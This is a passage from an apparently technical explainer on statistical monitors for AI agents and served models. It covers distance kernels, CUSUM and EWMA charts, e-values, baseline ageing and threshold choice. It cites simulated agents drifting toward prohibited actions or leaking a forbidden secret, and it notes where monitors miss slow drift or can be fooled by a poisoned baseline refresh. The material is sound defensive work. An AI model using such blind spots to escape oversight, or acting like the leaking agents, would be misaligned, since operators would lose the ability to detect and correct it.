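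They asked the models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. The altered versions used three lower levels of precision or added a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made. All the tests had an intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The best kernel, Hamming, counts the positions where two continuations have the same token, and its median detection rate was 77.4%.

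They also tried a kernel based on Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm:

| Model | Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Unaltered (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Hamming | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | Levenshtein | 14% | 15% | 16% | 7% |
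| Llama-3 70B | Hamming | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 70B | Levenshtein | 13% | 100% | 12% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | Hamming | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | Levenshtein | 11% | 19% | 12% | 5% |

The false-alarm rates are all close to 5% because each test's threshold comes from simulated comparisons of the original model with itself. The detection rates differ by up to 88 percentage points.

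Edit distance probably gives poor results because of how the kernel converts distance into similarity. The distance itself seems better suited to text than Hamming distance, since one inserted word shifts every later position and ruins the Hamming count. But the kernel's similarity score is e raised to minus the number of edits, so two texts 20 edits apart have a similarity of about two in a billion. As a result, nearly all pairs of different continuations look equally dissimilar. Exact-match kernels, and L1 and chi-square tests that treat each whole continuation as a category, have this weakness in a more extreme form because hardly any continuation appears twice in a small sample.

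The Hamming kernel also misses some differences, because it compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one version of an agent answers "refund approved" half the time and "exchange declined" the other half, while another version splits its answers evenly between "refund declined" and "exchange approved". The two versions never give the same answer, but the words at each position have the same frequencies, so the Hamming MMD is zero. Of the real alterations, the Hamming test had the most trouble detecting weights stored in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Its detection rate rose only slowly with more samples, while other tests reached perfect detection with enough samples.

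Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the original, so they flagged a service only if it differed from both. An operator with two acceptable versions of an agent can use the same rule, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the intended rate but misses more real differences.

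A large distance didn't always mean worse answers. On coding tasks, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. In some cases both versions were nearly always wrong, but in different ways. A batch alarm is therefore a reason to test the quality of the work, but by itself it is weak evidence that quality has fallen.

### Short questions instead of long answers

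Tests on long outputs are expensive to repeat, so some monitors request very short answers. Stability Monitor, the system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, sends 800 requests for each comparison, each for a few tokens, and embeds the answers. It calculates an energy distance for each prompt, adds up the distances and runs a permutation test against the first set of answers. It combines the p-values from successive comparisons before declaring a change.

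In the trials, the researchers ran a model on their own server and changed it without adjusting the monitor. They tried five kinds of change:

- a different model family (Qwen to Llama)
- a newer version of the same family
- different software for running the model
- 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights
- a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is)

The monitor detected the first four changes at the next comparison. Detecting the temperature change took 18 comparisons, or 14,400 requests, which is most of a day at the hourly rate used in the trials.

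Changing the temperature has little effect on an answer of a few tokens. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 0.7, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the first probability to about 73%. Detecting this change from one question would take roughly 7,000 answers from each version, at a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. Gao and colleagues, however, found temperature differences quite easy to detect, perhaps because small changes in every choice accumulate over a longer text.

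The trials provide little evidence about false alarms, because the model ran unchanged for only a few comparisons before each intervention. Results from live services are harder to interpret. In November 2025, nearly every comparison for one provider of the Kimi-K2 model triggered an alarm, while none did for the model creator's own service. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December matched a switch to new hardware.

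*Behavioral Fingerprints* acknowledges that a service may behave slightly differently every hour if it sends requests to a changing mix of machines. A permutation test counts every such difference as a change because it assumes that two normal batches come from exactly the same distribution. If normal batches vary, the operator can apply the rank rule to whole batches, for example by measuring the distance from the baseline for 99 ordinary days and raising an alarm only when a new day's distance exceeds all of theirs. The expected false-alarm rate is then 1%, which accounts for the usual variation between days. This method takes more than three months of data, and the days must be comparable.

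Chi-square becomes practical again when each question has only a handful of possible answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, 2026) use five such questions, for example asking the model to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours. They collect 1,000 answers to each question from a trusted source and 50 from the service under test, run Pearson's chi-square on each question and combine the five p-values.

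Across 16 recent models and all 240 ways of substituting one for another, the average evidence for a change was clearly stronger than when no model had been substituted. For four models examined more closely, the test made the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time on average with 50 answers per question. Cases without a substitution make up only one sixteenth of that average, so the false-alarm rate could be almost 8%. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

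For some models, small changes to the system prompt or settings triggered an alarm even though the model had not changed. Miao and colleagues treat this as a limitation because they want to identify which model the service runs. The operator of the shop's agent may also want to know about such changes, but would need to rule them out before blaming the provider.

### Watching the mix of actions for drift

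Frequency distances can also give early warning if an agent's ordinary actions change before it does anything forbidden. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulates a population of agents that choose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In half of the 200 trials, the agents drift in two phases. For 70 steps the shares shift among the permitted actions, and the prohibited action becomes common only after that. A violation occurs when the prohibited action exceeds 10% of decisions.

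Two monitors each received 400 decisions per step and had a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. One measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence of all eight action shares from their expected values, and the other tracked only the share of the prohibited action. The first raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the second.

The result depends on how de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built the drift, and they say it doesn't show that monitoring all eight shares is generally better. A monitor of the prohibited action can't react while only permitted actions are changing. If the agents had gone straight to the prohibited action, that monitor would probably have been at least as fast, since the other seven shares would only have added noise. The early alarm would have been false if the permitted actions had changed for a harmless reason, such as a new type of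 customer request.

These distances can also miss slow drift if the baseline keeps updating, as in the earlier example of the escalation rate. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated an agent whose mix of safe, borderline and risky tools moved gradually from 75/20/5 to 15/75/10 over 250 steps. A monitor compared recent calls with the agent's own history, which kept growing to include the drift. Its Jensen–Shannon score peaked at 0.388 and had fallen to 0.270 by the last step, when the agent was furthest from its original behaviour.

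Fernandez proposes a baseline frozen at deployment, and the score measured against it did keep rising. But that score is a weighted mixture of tool frequencies, tool risk and how deeply agents delegate work to one another, so its final value of 0.217 can't be compared directly with 0.270. The fall from the peak is still good evidence against relying on the agent's own history alone.

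## Testing again and again over time

If a monitor compares each hour's batch with the baseline and has a 1% false-alarm rate per check, it raises a false alarm every 100 hours on average, or about once every four days. If the 168 checks in a week are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^168, or about 82%.

The average run length is the average number of checks until an alarm. It is one divided by the false-alarm rate when nothing is wrong, and one divided by the detection rate once a lasting fault has begun. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2007) give both formulas for charts based on Mahalanobis distance in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*. The single-run monitor that detected 22% of runs centred on A would need 4.5 runs on average to detect a permanent shift to A. Repeated checks cause more false alarms but also give the monitor more chances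 to detect a lasting fault.

The number of checks before the first false alarm varies widely around its average. If the average is 100, about one monitor in ten raises a false alarm within ten checks, and one in 20 raises none for about 300. A first week without false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is right.

Consecutive checks often share data. If each hourly check covers the last 24 hours, one odd hour can cause up to 24 alarms in a row. In the long run 1% of checks still raise false alarms, but these come in clusters with longer gaps between them. The number of clusters is a better guide to the reviewers' workload than the number of alarms.

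### Steps within a run

A monitor that scores every step repeats its test within a single run. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the effect of this repetition. In the experiment, one AI agent keeps asking another for a secret that the second agent's operator has forbidden it to share. Before each call to the language model, a small trained classifier reads the second agent's activations and raises an alarm if it predicts an imminent leak. The classifier is not a distance test, but alarms add up over repeated tests in the same way for any score.

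Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. In test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, the classifier caught 31 of 38 leaking calls. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent came under pressure but never leaked. These episodes had a median of 23 calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a flag, about 69% of the episodes would contain at least one. The actual share was 59%, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes.

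Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer sees about one call in 18, but if it stops the agent, more than half of the well-behaved runs never finish.

Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, at which only about one well-behaved episode in 20 raised any alarm. It caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak, and even this figure is uncertain because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes, only about 50 of which were well-behaved. A threshold set on the classifier's own training episodes flagged 29% of well-behaved test episodes instead of 5%, the same kind of error that scoring a baseline against itself causes.

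If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a 10-step run has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm and a 50-step run has a 92% chance. A threshold based on each normal run's highest score, like Dubey's, corrects the overall false alarm rate, but long runs still raise more false alarms than short ones.

### Stricter thresholds and repeated alarms

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a week of hourly checks below 1%, the operator can give each check a rate of 0.01/168, or 0.006%. This works even if the checks are dependent, but it makes detection slower. Suppose the distances of normal batches follow a bell curve and a fault raises them by three standard deviations:

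- With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above average. The monitor detects the fault on 75% of checks, so it takes 1.3 checks on average.
- With a rate of 0.006%, the threshold is 3.85 standard deviations above average. The monitor detects the fault on 20% of checks, so it takes 5.1 checks on average.

Setting such a strict threshold with the rank rule would also take 16,799 normal batches, which is nearly two years of hourly data.

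Alternatively, the operator can keep the 1% threshold and act only on two alarms in a row. If the checks are independent, this gives a false alarm every 10,100 checks on average, and the fault in the example takes an average of 3.1 checks to detect. But neighbouring hours are rarely independent. A busy evening can raise the distance for several hours, which makes false alarms much more frequent than the calculation suggests.

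### Moving averages and running totals

A rule that only counts alarms treats a batch just below the threshold the same as an ordinary one. But ten batches in a row just below the threshold are strong evidence of a fault, and two long-established methods use this evidence. Both start from the standardised distance yᵢ of batch i, which is its distance minus the normal average, divided by the normal standard deviation.

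The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is

zᵢ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁, starting from z₀ = 0.

With λ = 0.25, the newest batch has a weight of 25%, the one before it 18.75%, and so on. When nothing is wrong, the standard deviation of z soon settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)). The alarm limit is some multiple L of this value, so λ = 0.25 and L = 3 give a limit of 1.13.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Ewan Page introduced in 1954, is a running total that can't fall below zero:

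Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total C exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the total fall back when nothing is wrong. Because the total stops at zero, months of good behaviour can't offset a later fault. Suppose the standardised distances on seven days are 0.4, −0.9, 1.3, 0.8, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.9. With k = 0.5, the totals are 0, 0, 0.8, 1.1, 2.2, 2.8 and 4.2. A threshold of h = 4 gives an alarm on the seventh day, although no single day's distance reached two standard deviations.

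Setting k to half the shift the operator most wants to detect gives the shortest delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time between false alarms (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). A common setting is k = 0.5 with h = 4 or 5. When the monitor watches for shifts in both directions, this setting produces a false alarm about every 168 checks on average with h = 4, and about every 465 with h = 5.

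Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated average run lengths for independent observations that follow a bell curve. The table compares some of their results with the standard figures for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Each entry is the average number of checks until an alarm:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single check | EWMA, λ = 0.25 | EWMA, λ = 0.05 | CUSUM |
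|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 48.2 | 28.8 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 54.6 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

With hourly checks, the EWMA, the CUSUM and a threshold on single checks each raise a false alarm about once every three weeks. The EWMA and the CUSUM detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 11 hours, while the threshold on single checks takes more than two days. Heavy smoothing delays the detection of large shifts, because one extreme value has little weight. A single batch five standard deviations above average raises an EWMA with λ = 0.1 by only 2.2 of its own standard deviations, which is below its alarm limit of 2.8. The operator therefore needs a threshold on single checks as well, and Lucas and Saccucci describe a chart that combines the two.

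Accumulating evidence across checks also reduces false alarms with only a small increase in detection delay. With the best λ for a shift of one standard deviation, increasing the average time between false alarms from 500 to 5,000 checks raises the delay from 10.2 checks to 15.2. With a threshold on single checks, the same change raises the delay from about 55 checks to about 305.

After a software update, a fault may be present from the first check, and an average that starts at zero can be slow to reach the alarm limit. Lucas and Saccucci suggest running two averages, one starting halfway to the upper limit and the other halfway to the lower one. In their example of a fault present from the start, this gave an alarm at the third observation instead of the sixth. The method also slightly raises the chance of a false alarm soon after each restart.

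These run lengths won't be exact for a real monitor. Distances are often skewed, and an unusually large one strongly affects a running total. An operator can check the settings by replaying several months of normal data in its original order and counting the alarms.

Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, used these charts with Mahalanobis and cosine distance to check images sent to medical AI systems. They simulated a stream of 100 chest X-rays a day in which the share of unsuitable images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%. The monitor detected the change within two days. They found that thresholds of three standard deviations worked best for judging individual images, while CUSUM was better for detecting small, lasting changes. The unsuitable images were other types of scan, which are probably easier to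 recognise than a subtle change in an agent's behaviour.

### Smoothing the vector or the distance

With several features, the operator can smooth the distances, as above, or smooth the behaviour vectors and then calculate one distance. The multivariate EWMA smooths the vectors:

zᵢ = λ(xᵢ − μ) + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

T² = ((2 − λ)/λ) × zᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ zᵢ

T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the smoothed vector from zero, calculated using the smoothed vector's smaller variance. TIBCO's *Common Types of Multivariate Control Charts* notes that operators usually set the T² limit to give the average run length they want.

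If a fault keeps pushing runs in the same direction, smoothing the vectors works much better than smoothing the squared distances, because random deviations in different directions largely cancel out. Suppose there are ten features, λ is 0.1, and a fault shifts runs by one standard deviation in one direction. The squared distance of a normal run averages 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Smoothing the squared distances reduces that standard deviation to about 1.0, but the fault raises their average by only 1, or about one standard deviation. If the operator smooths the vectors first, the fault eventually adds 19 to a squared distance that normally averages 10, an increase of more than four standard deviations. The smoothed vector takes seven checks to cover half of the shift and 22 to cover 90% of it.

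Smoothing the vectors from successive runs hides faults whose direction changes from run to run, such as an agent becoming erratic, because the deviations cancel out. Smoothed distances still rise when these faults occur.

The multivariate CUSUM also adds up vectors. At each check, a common version adds the new deviation xᵢ − μ to the previous total and calculates the Mahalanobis length of the new total. If that length is at most k, the monitor resets the total to zero. Otherwise it shortens the total by k and raises an alarm if the remaining length is greater than h.

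In *A multivariate exponentially weighted moving average control chart*, Lowry, Woodall, Champ and Rigdon found that their chart and multivariate CUSUM charts have similar run lengths. They recommend combining either chart with a threshold on single checks because of inertia. If the smoothed vector is on one side of the baseline when a fault pushes runs to the other side, the fault first has to cancel the old deviation.

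### E-values

EWMA and CUSUM control the average time between false alarms. E-values can instead limit the chance that a monitor ever raises one, however often the operator checks it. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from a check, and its average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. The operator multiplies the e-values together:

Mₜ = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₜ.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, implies that the chance of M ever reaching 100 is at most 1% if nothing changes. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game. If the chance of reaching £100 were above 1%, the gambler could make a profit on average by stopping there, which a fair game doesn't allow. The operator can therefore look at M at any time and use its value to decide whether to continue.

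One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 gives 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. If a fault produces a p-value of 0.05 at every check, each check multiplies the running product M by 2.24, and M passes 100 at the sixth check.

The cost is a long delay when a fault begins late. While nothing is wrong, M typically shrinks by about 18% per check. If the same fault starts after 100 normal checks, M takes about 30 further checks to reach 100, because it first has to recover what it lost. The usual solution is to restart from 1 whenever M falls below it:

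Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) × eₜ.

This is a CUSUM on a log scale. It no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the average number of checks between false alarms is at least as large as the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 10,000, false alarms are therefore at least 10,000 checks apart on average, and the test detects the fault in the example within 12 checks.

The guarantees require each e-value to average at most 1 given everything that came before. Conformal p-values from a single held-out set break this condition because every check depends on the same set. If that set's distances are unusually small, every later p-value tends to be too small and M may grow indefinitely. Stability Monitor, which combines p-values from successive comparisons with one baseline, can have the same problem. Using fresh normal runs for each check would avoid it, but few operators have enough runs.

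### An alarm rule that adapts to noise

Random variation differs from system to system, so a single fixed threshold can be too sensitive for some and too lax for others. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a trial of a rule that adjusts to each system, run hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). A year of hourly sampling would cost about $0.14 per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test on long outputs.

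The rule has four steps:

1. Average the log probability of each candidate token over the latest 24 answers, and separately over the 24 answers before those.
2. Calculate S, the average absolute gap between the two sets of averages. This is an L1 distance divided by the number of tokens.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of S over a running window of 100 values for the same endpoint.
4. Raise an alarm if S is at least 12 standard deviations above that mean and also above 1.0.

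Suppose S for a noisy endpoint averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its threshold, 12 standard deviations above the average, is 1.5. For a very stable endpoint with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the same rule would give a threshold of only 0.17, so the minimum of 1.0 applies instead. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

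A threshold of twelve standard deviations is strict, but the trial included about 375,000 hourly checks. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 3,750 false alarms, and a threshold of three standard deviations about 500 if S followed a bell curve. The trial's rule flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed changes, the live trial's false-alarm and detection rates cannot be calculated. The jumps are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a change in hardware or software could cause one without altering the model.

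The rule can also miss gradual changes, because it compares each day with the day before. A total change of 2.0 spread evenly over 30 days would give an S of only about 0.07. It could miss a second change within about four days of a large one, because the large change raises the running standard deviation for the next 100 hours.

### A moving average with Mahalanobis distance

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes AMDM, a monitor for AI agents that combines moving averages with Mahalanobis distance. AMDM groups about 15 measurements, such as delay, cost and user feedback, into five scores. It raises an alarm if any score is too far from its own exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), or if the Mahalanobis distance of all five scores exceeds the chi-squared threshold, which is 15.1 for a 1% false-alarm rate.

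In ten simulated runs with agents drifting away from their goal, AMDM had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed limits on each measurement. It also detected the drift faster, in 5.6 seconds instead of 12.3. But these false-alarm rates are hard to compare because the methods may have had different detection rates. When every method detected 95% of anomalies, the false-alarm rates were:

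| Method | False-alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|
| AMDM | 7.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 10.4% |
| EWMA alone | 12.2% |
| Fixed limits | 18.6% |

AMDM is still the best of the four, but at a 7.5% rate it would raise a false alarm about every 13 checks. The evidence is also weak because the study has one author and its main results come from simulations. AMDM raises an alarm when either of its tests does, so with the same thresholds it can't have fewer false alarms than either test alone. But Shukla reports false alarm rates of 0.9% for AMDM, 2.8% for the EWMA alone and 3.1% for Mahalanobis distance alone. The thresholds probably differed, or the 0.9% counts only some of the alarms.

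Lucas and Saccucci compare the EWMA with a fixed target, so the effect of a small lasting shift builds up. AMDM instead compares the latest score with the EWMA, which follows any slow change. With Shukla's λ of 0.25, a score that rises by 0.1 standard deviations at every step stays only 0.3 standard deviations above its EWMA. After 100 steps the score has risen by ten standard deviations, but the gap is still too small to trigger an alarm.

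### Thresholds that age

A threshold can also become wrong because normal data change. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ship radios. Ships broadcast their identity and position, but any transmitter can claim to be any ship. Small imperfections in a transmitter's electronics leave a recognisable pattern in its signal, which the researchers used to detect unknown transmitters in the Istanbul Strait.

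Their detector is a CUSUM built on nearest-neighbour distance. A neural network turns each short transmission, or burst, into a vector of 512 numbers. The detector adds up the Euclidean distances to the ten nearest baseline vectors and turns the result into a p-value using held-out bursts from known ships. The running total is

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + ln(0.095/pₜ)).

A typical burst with a p-value of 0.5 subtracts 1.7 from the total, and a burst with a p-value of 0.01 adds 2.3. The same method would work for an agent's runs with any distance. Unlike Sun and colleagues, Abdul Razak and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length one, because doing so reduced detection in three tests.

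A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on groups of 50 bursts from the first recording session flagged 20.9% of groups from known ships ten or more days later. AUROC fell only from 0.967 to 0.956, because distances had grown for known ships but were still usually larger for unknown ones. An operator who checks only AUROC can therefore miss a fourfold rise in false alarms. The small loss of AUROC that Naagarajan and Streif found with an outdated baseline could likewise come with many more false alarms.

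In the same data, a theoretical guarantee did not hold after such a change. At one threshold, a formula that assumes unchanged, independent data gives an average of at least 21,000 bursts between false alarms, but the measured average was about 108.

Abdul Razak and colleagues also offer a way to detect when a baseline has aged. If new normal runs resemble the held-out ones, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of −ln p is 1. In their data, the average was 1.00 when they split bursts from one session at random, 1.48 for bursts recorded at least half an hour after the baseline, and 1.61 after ten or more days. Most of the ageing therefore happened almost immediately. The random split hid this because 91% of its test bursts came within a minute of a training burst from the same ship. Operators should hold out runs from a later period instead of a random sample from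 the same one.

For an agent with 500 runs a day, the daily average of −ln p has a standard error of about 0.045 if the runs are independent, so a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 would stand out. The average can't distinguish a harmless change from a fault that affects many runs, but an operator who sees it rise can investigate before false alarms accumulate.

Resetting the threshold solved most of the problem. Abdul Razak and colleagues reset it using the first quarter of the known ships' later bursts, which took 4.7 hours of a 30-hour recording. On the remaining data, false alarms fell to an average of 5.3% across five versions of the neural network, with a range of 3.0% to 9.2%. The detection rate was 88.8%. Using only the first tenth of the bursts gave 2.2% false alarms but reduced detection to 71.4%.

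The higher threshold also takes longer to reach. In tests on the whole recording, the median delay was 5.8 bursts with a low threshold and 16.4 bursts with the refreshed thresholds. The share of normal groups that raised an alarm fell from 13.8% to 5.1%.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Refreshing a monitor relies on the new data being normal. Abdul Razak and colleagues point out that an attacker who transmits during the refresh would be treated as a known ship and raise the threshold. If an operator refreshes a monitor every week, there are 52 occasions a year when a fault could be included in the data treated as normal.

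A rolling baseline can absorb a slow drift, as with the creeping escalation rate, and even a CUSUM may then miss it. Suppose the average number of tokens per run rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and the operator runs a daily CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. Ignoring random variation, the two kinds of baseline give very different results:

- With a fixed baseline, the gap exceeds 0.5 after day 10 and the total passes 5 on day 24. By then the average has moved by 1.2 standard deviations.
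- With a baseline made from the previous seven days, the gap never exceeds 0.2 standard deviations. That is less than k, so the total stays at zero however far the average moves.

A longer baseline window helps detect slow drift. When the baseline is the previous 30 days, the gap settles at about 0.78 standard deviations and the running total builds up, but an even slower drift would still go undetected.

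A fixed baseline goes out of date. The ship data suggest this can happen within days, and within an hour for some systems.

An operator who tests against a rolling baseline, and occasionally against an old one, should split the false-alarm budget between the two. The old baseline should change only after somebody has reviewed the difference and judged the new behaviour acceptable.

Thresholds can rise gradually in the same way. A threshold that rises by 2% at each weekly refresh is 2.8 times its original value after a year, so the operator should compare each new threshold with the original as well as with last week's.

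## Choosing an operating point when real anomalies are rare

Suppose the shop's agent completes 10,000 runs a day and five of them are real anomalies. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags four of the five, along with about 100 of the 9,995 normal runs. Only four of the 104 alarms are real, so the precision is 3.8%.

The general formula comes from the same count. Let π be the share of runs that are anomalous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Of all runs, a share dπ are anomalies that raise an alarm, and a share f(1 − π) are normal runs that raise one. Therefore

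precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When anomalies are rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate f than on the detection rate d. In the example, perfect detection would raise precision only to 4.8%, while cutting f to 0.1% with d unchanged would raise it to 29%.

Reviewers get 25 false alarms for every true alarm, even though this monitor is good by the usual standards. If the distances of normal and anomalous runs follow bell curves with the same spread, a detection rate of 80% at 1% false alarms means the curves' centres are 3.17 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.987.

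Misses are also hard to find when anomalies are rare. The monitor raises no alarm on about 9,896 runs a day, and one of those is anomalous. A reviewer who read 100 of them at random each day would find the missed one on about one day in 100. Complaints and incorrect refunds are a more practical way to find misses.

### Precision at realistic failure rates

Precision measured on a test set can be badly misleading if the test set contains too many failures. In Naagarajan and Streif's smaller set of customer-service runs, 144 of the 165 runs failed, so nearly any alarm was correct. They used the formula to estimate the precision of their combined score where failures are rarer:

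| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision, test set (87% fail) | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.6% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 63.2% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

If 1% of runs fail, at least nine in ten alarms are false at either setting.

The best score also depends on the operating point. At a 5% false alarm rate, the combined score detects more anomalies than the text distance (49.3%) or the activation distance (47.2%). At 20%, the text distance detects the most (78.5%), although 21 normal runs are too few to settle the order.

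Axelsson applied the argument about rare events to software that detects break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detects all 20 of those records, its false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it detects only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are real at the same false-alarm rate.

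Axelsson noted that the assumptions may not suit a detector for stolen accounts, because an impostor leaves traces in many records. Similarly, a faulty update or a malicious customer may affect dozens of an agent's runs, so anomalies are less rare when the operator groups runs by version or customer.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that supports his concern. At one such centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

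### Setting the threshold by review capacity

Naagarajan and Streif advise operators to set the threshold by how many alarms their team can handle. If reviewers can read 20 alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.17%. With the bell curves above, this lowers the share of real anomalies detected from 80% to 59%, and about 17 of the 20 alarms are false.

A better distance puts more real anomalies among those 20 alarms. If it separates the two curves by four standard deviations instead of 3.17, about 16 of the alarms are false and four are real. The reviewers read the same number of alarms but find about 85% of the anomalies.

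The difference is larger when one distance misses almost every case of a fault. At a false-alarm rate of 0.17%, Mahalanobis distance detects about 85% of runs centred on B, the run with more tool calls but fewer tokens than usual, while standardised Euclidean distance detects less than 1%. Giving the reviewers more time would hardly help, because the standardised distance detects only 2% of these runs even with 100 false alarms a day.

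### Setting the threshold by cost

The capacity rule ignores how much damage a miss does. To include it, an operator needs the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more common a given distance is among anomalous runs than among normal ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a run with this distance is anomalous are

L × π/(1 − π).

An alarm is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule:

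raise an alarm if L > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π.

The last factor is the odds that a run is normal, which in the example are 9,995 to 5, or 1,999 to 1. If a false alarm costs £5 of a reviewer's time and a miss costs £1,000, L has to exceed 0.005 × 1,999, or about 10. The table shows the resulting thresholds for the two distances and for three possible costs of a miss:

| Cost of a miss | L must exceed | First distance: false alarms a day | Detection | Better distance: false alarms a day | Detection |
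|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 100 | 12 | 55% | 8 | 80% |
| £1,000 | 10 | 104 | 80% | 50 | 92% |
| £100,000 | 0.1 | 1,960 | 99% | 770 | 99.5% |

In the middle row, the better distance halves the false alarms and detects more anomalies. The total daily cost of false alarms and misses falls from about £1,500 to £635. Under the capacity rule, a better distance improves only detection, because the number of alarms stays fixed.

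Operators rarely know L, because they have few examples of real anomalies. They can more easily apply an equivalent rule and keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional anomaly detected brings fewer than 200 additional false alarms. The limit is 200 because a missed anomaly costs £1,000 and a false alarm costs £5. Injected faults can provide a rough count of the additional anomalies detected.

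The best operating point also depends on the assumed rate of anomalies. If there is one a day instead of five, L has to exceed 50, and the best false-alarm rate for the first distance falls from 1% to 0.24%. An operator who doesn't know the rate to within a factor of five could reasonably start with the capacity rule and revise the threshold after reviewing alarms for a few months.

### Graded responses

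The right threshold also depends on what an alarm does. Reading a transcript costs a few minutes, but blocking a legitimate refund may lose a customer. Narayanan and Nagaraj, whose threshold calibration for banks' AI agents came up earlier, argue that a single cutoff merges the question of whether somebody should look with the question of whether the agent should stop. They use two levels:

- A soft flag applies when the distance is between one and 1.5 times the threshold. The agent keeps working while a person reads a random sample of its recent reasoning.
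- A hard flag applies when the distance is more than 1.5 times the threshold, or when a soft flag stays open for longer than two, five or 14 days, depending on how much harm the agent could do. The agent goes offline until it passes its validation tests again.

Most false alarms then lead only to a review, which takes little effort and is reversible. But the factor of 1.5 doesn't carry over to other monitors, because distances in the simulation vary so little that a normal batch would almost never reach 1.5 times the threshold. For squared Mahalanobis distance with two features, the 5% threshold is 5.99, and about 1.1% of normal runs exceed 1.5 times that value. A company with 10,000 normal runs a day would block about 110 of them. The hard threshold should therefore have its own false-alarm rate. The deadline is also risky for a small team, because agents go offline if nobody has time to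 review their false alarms.

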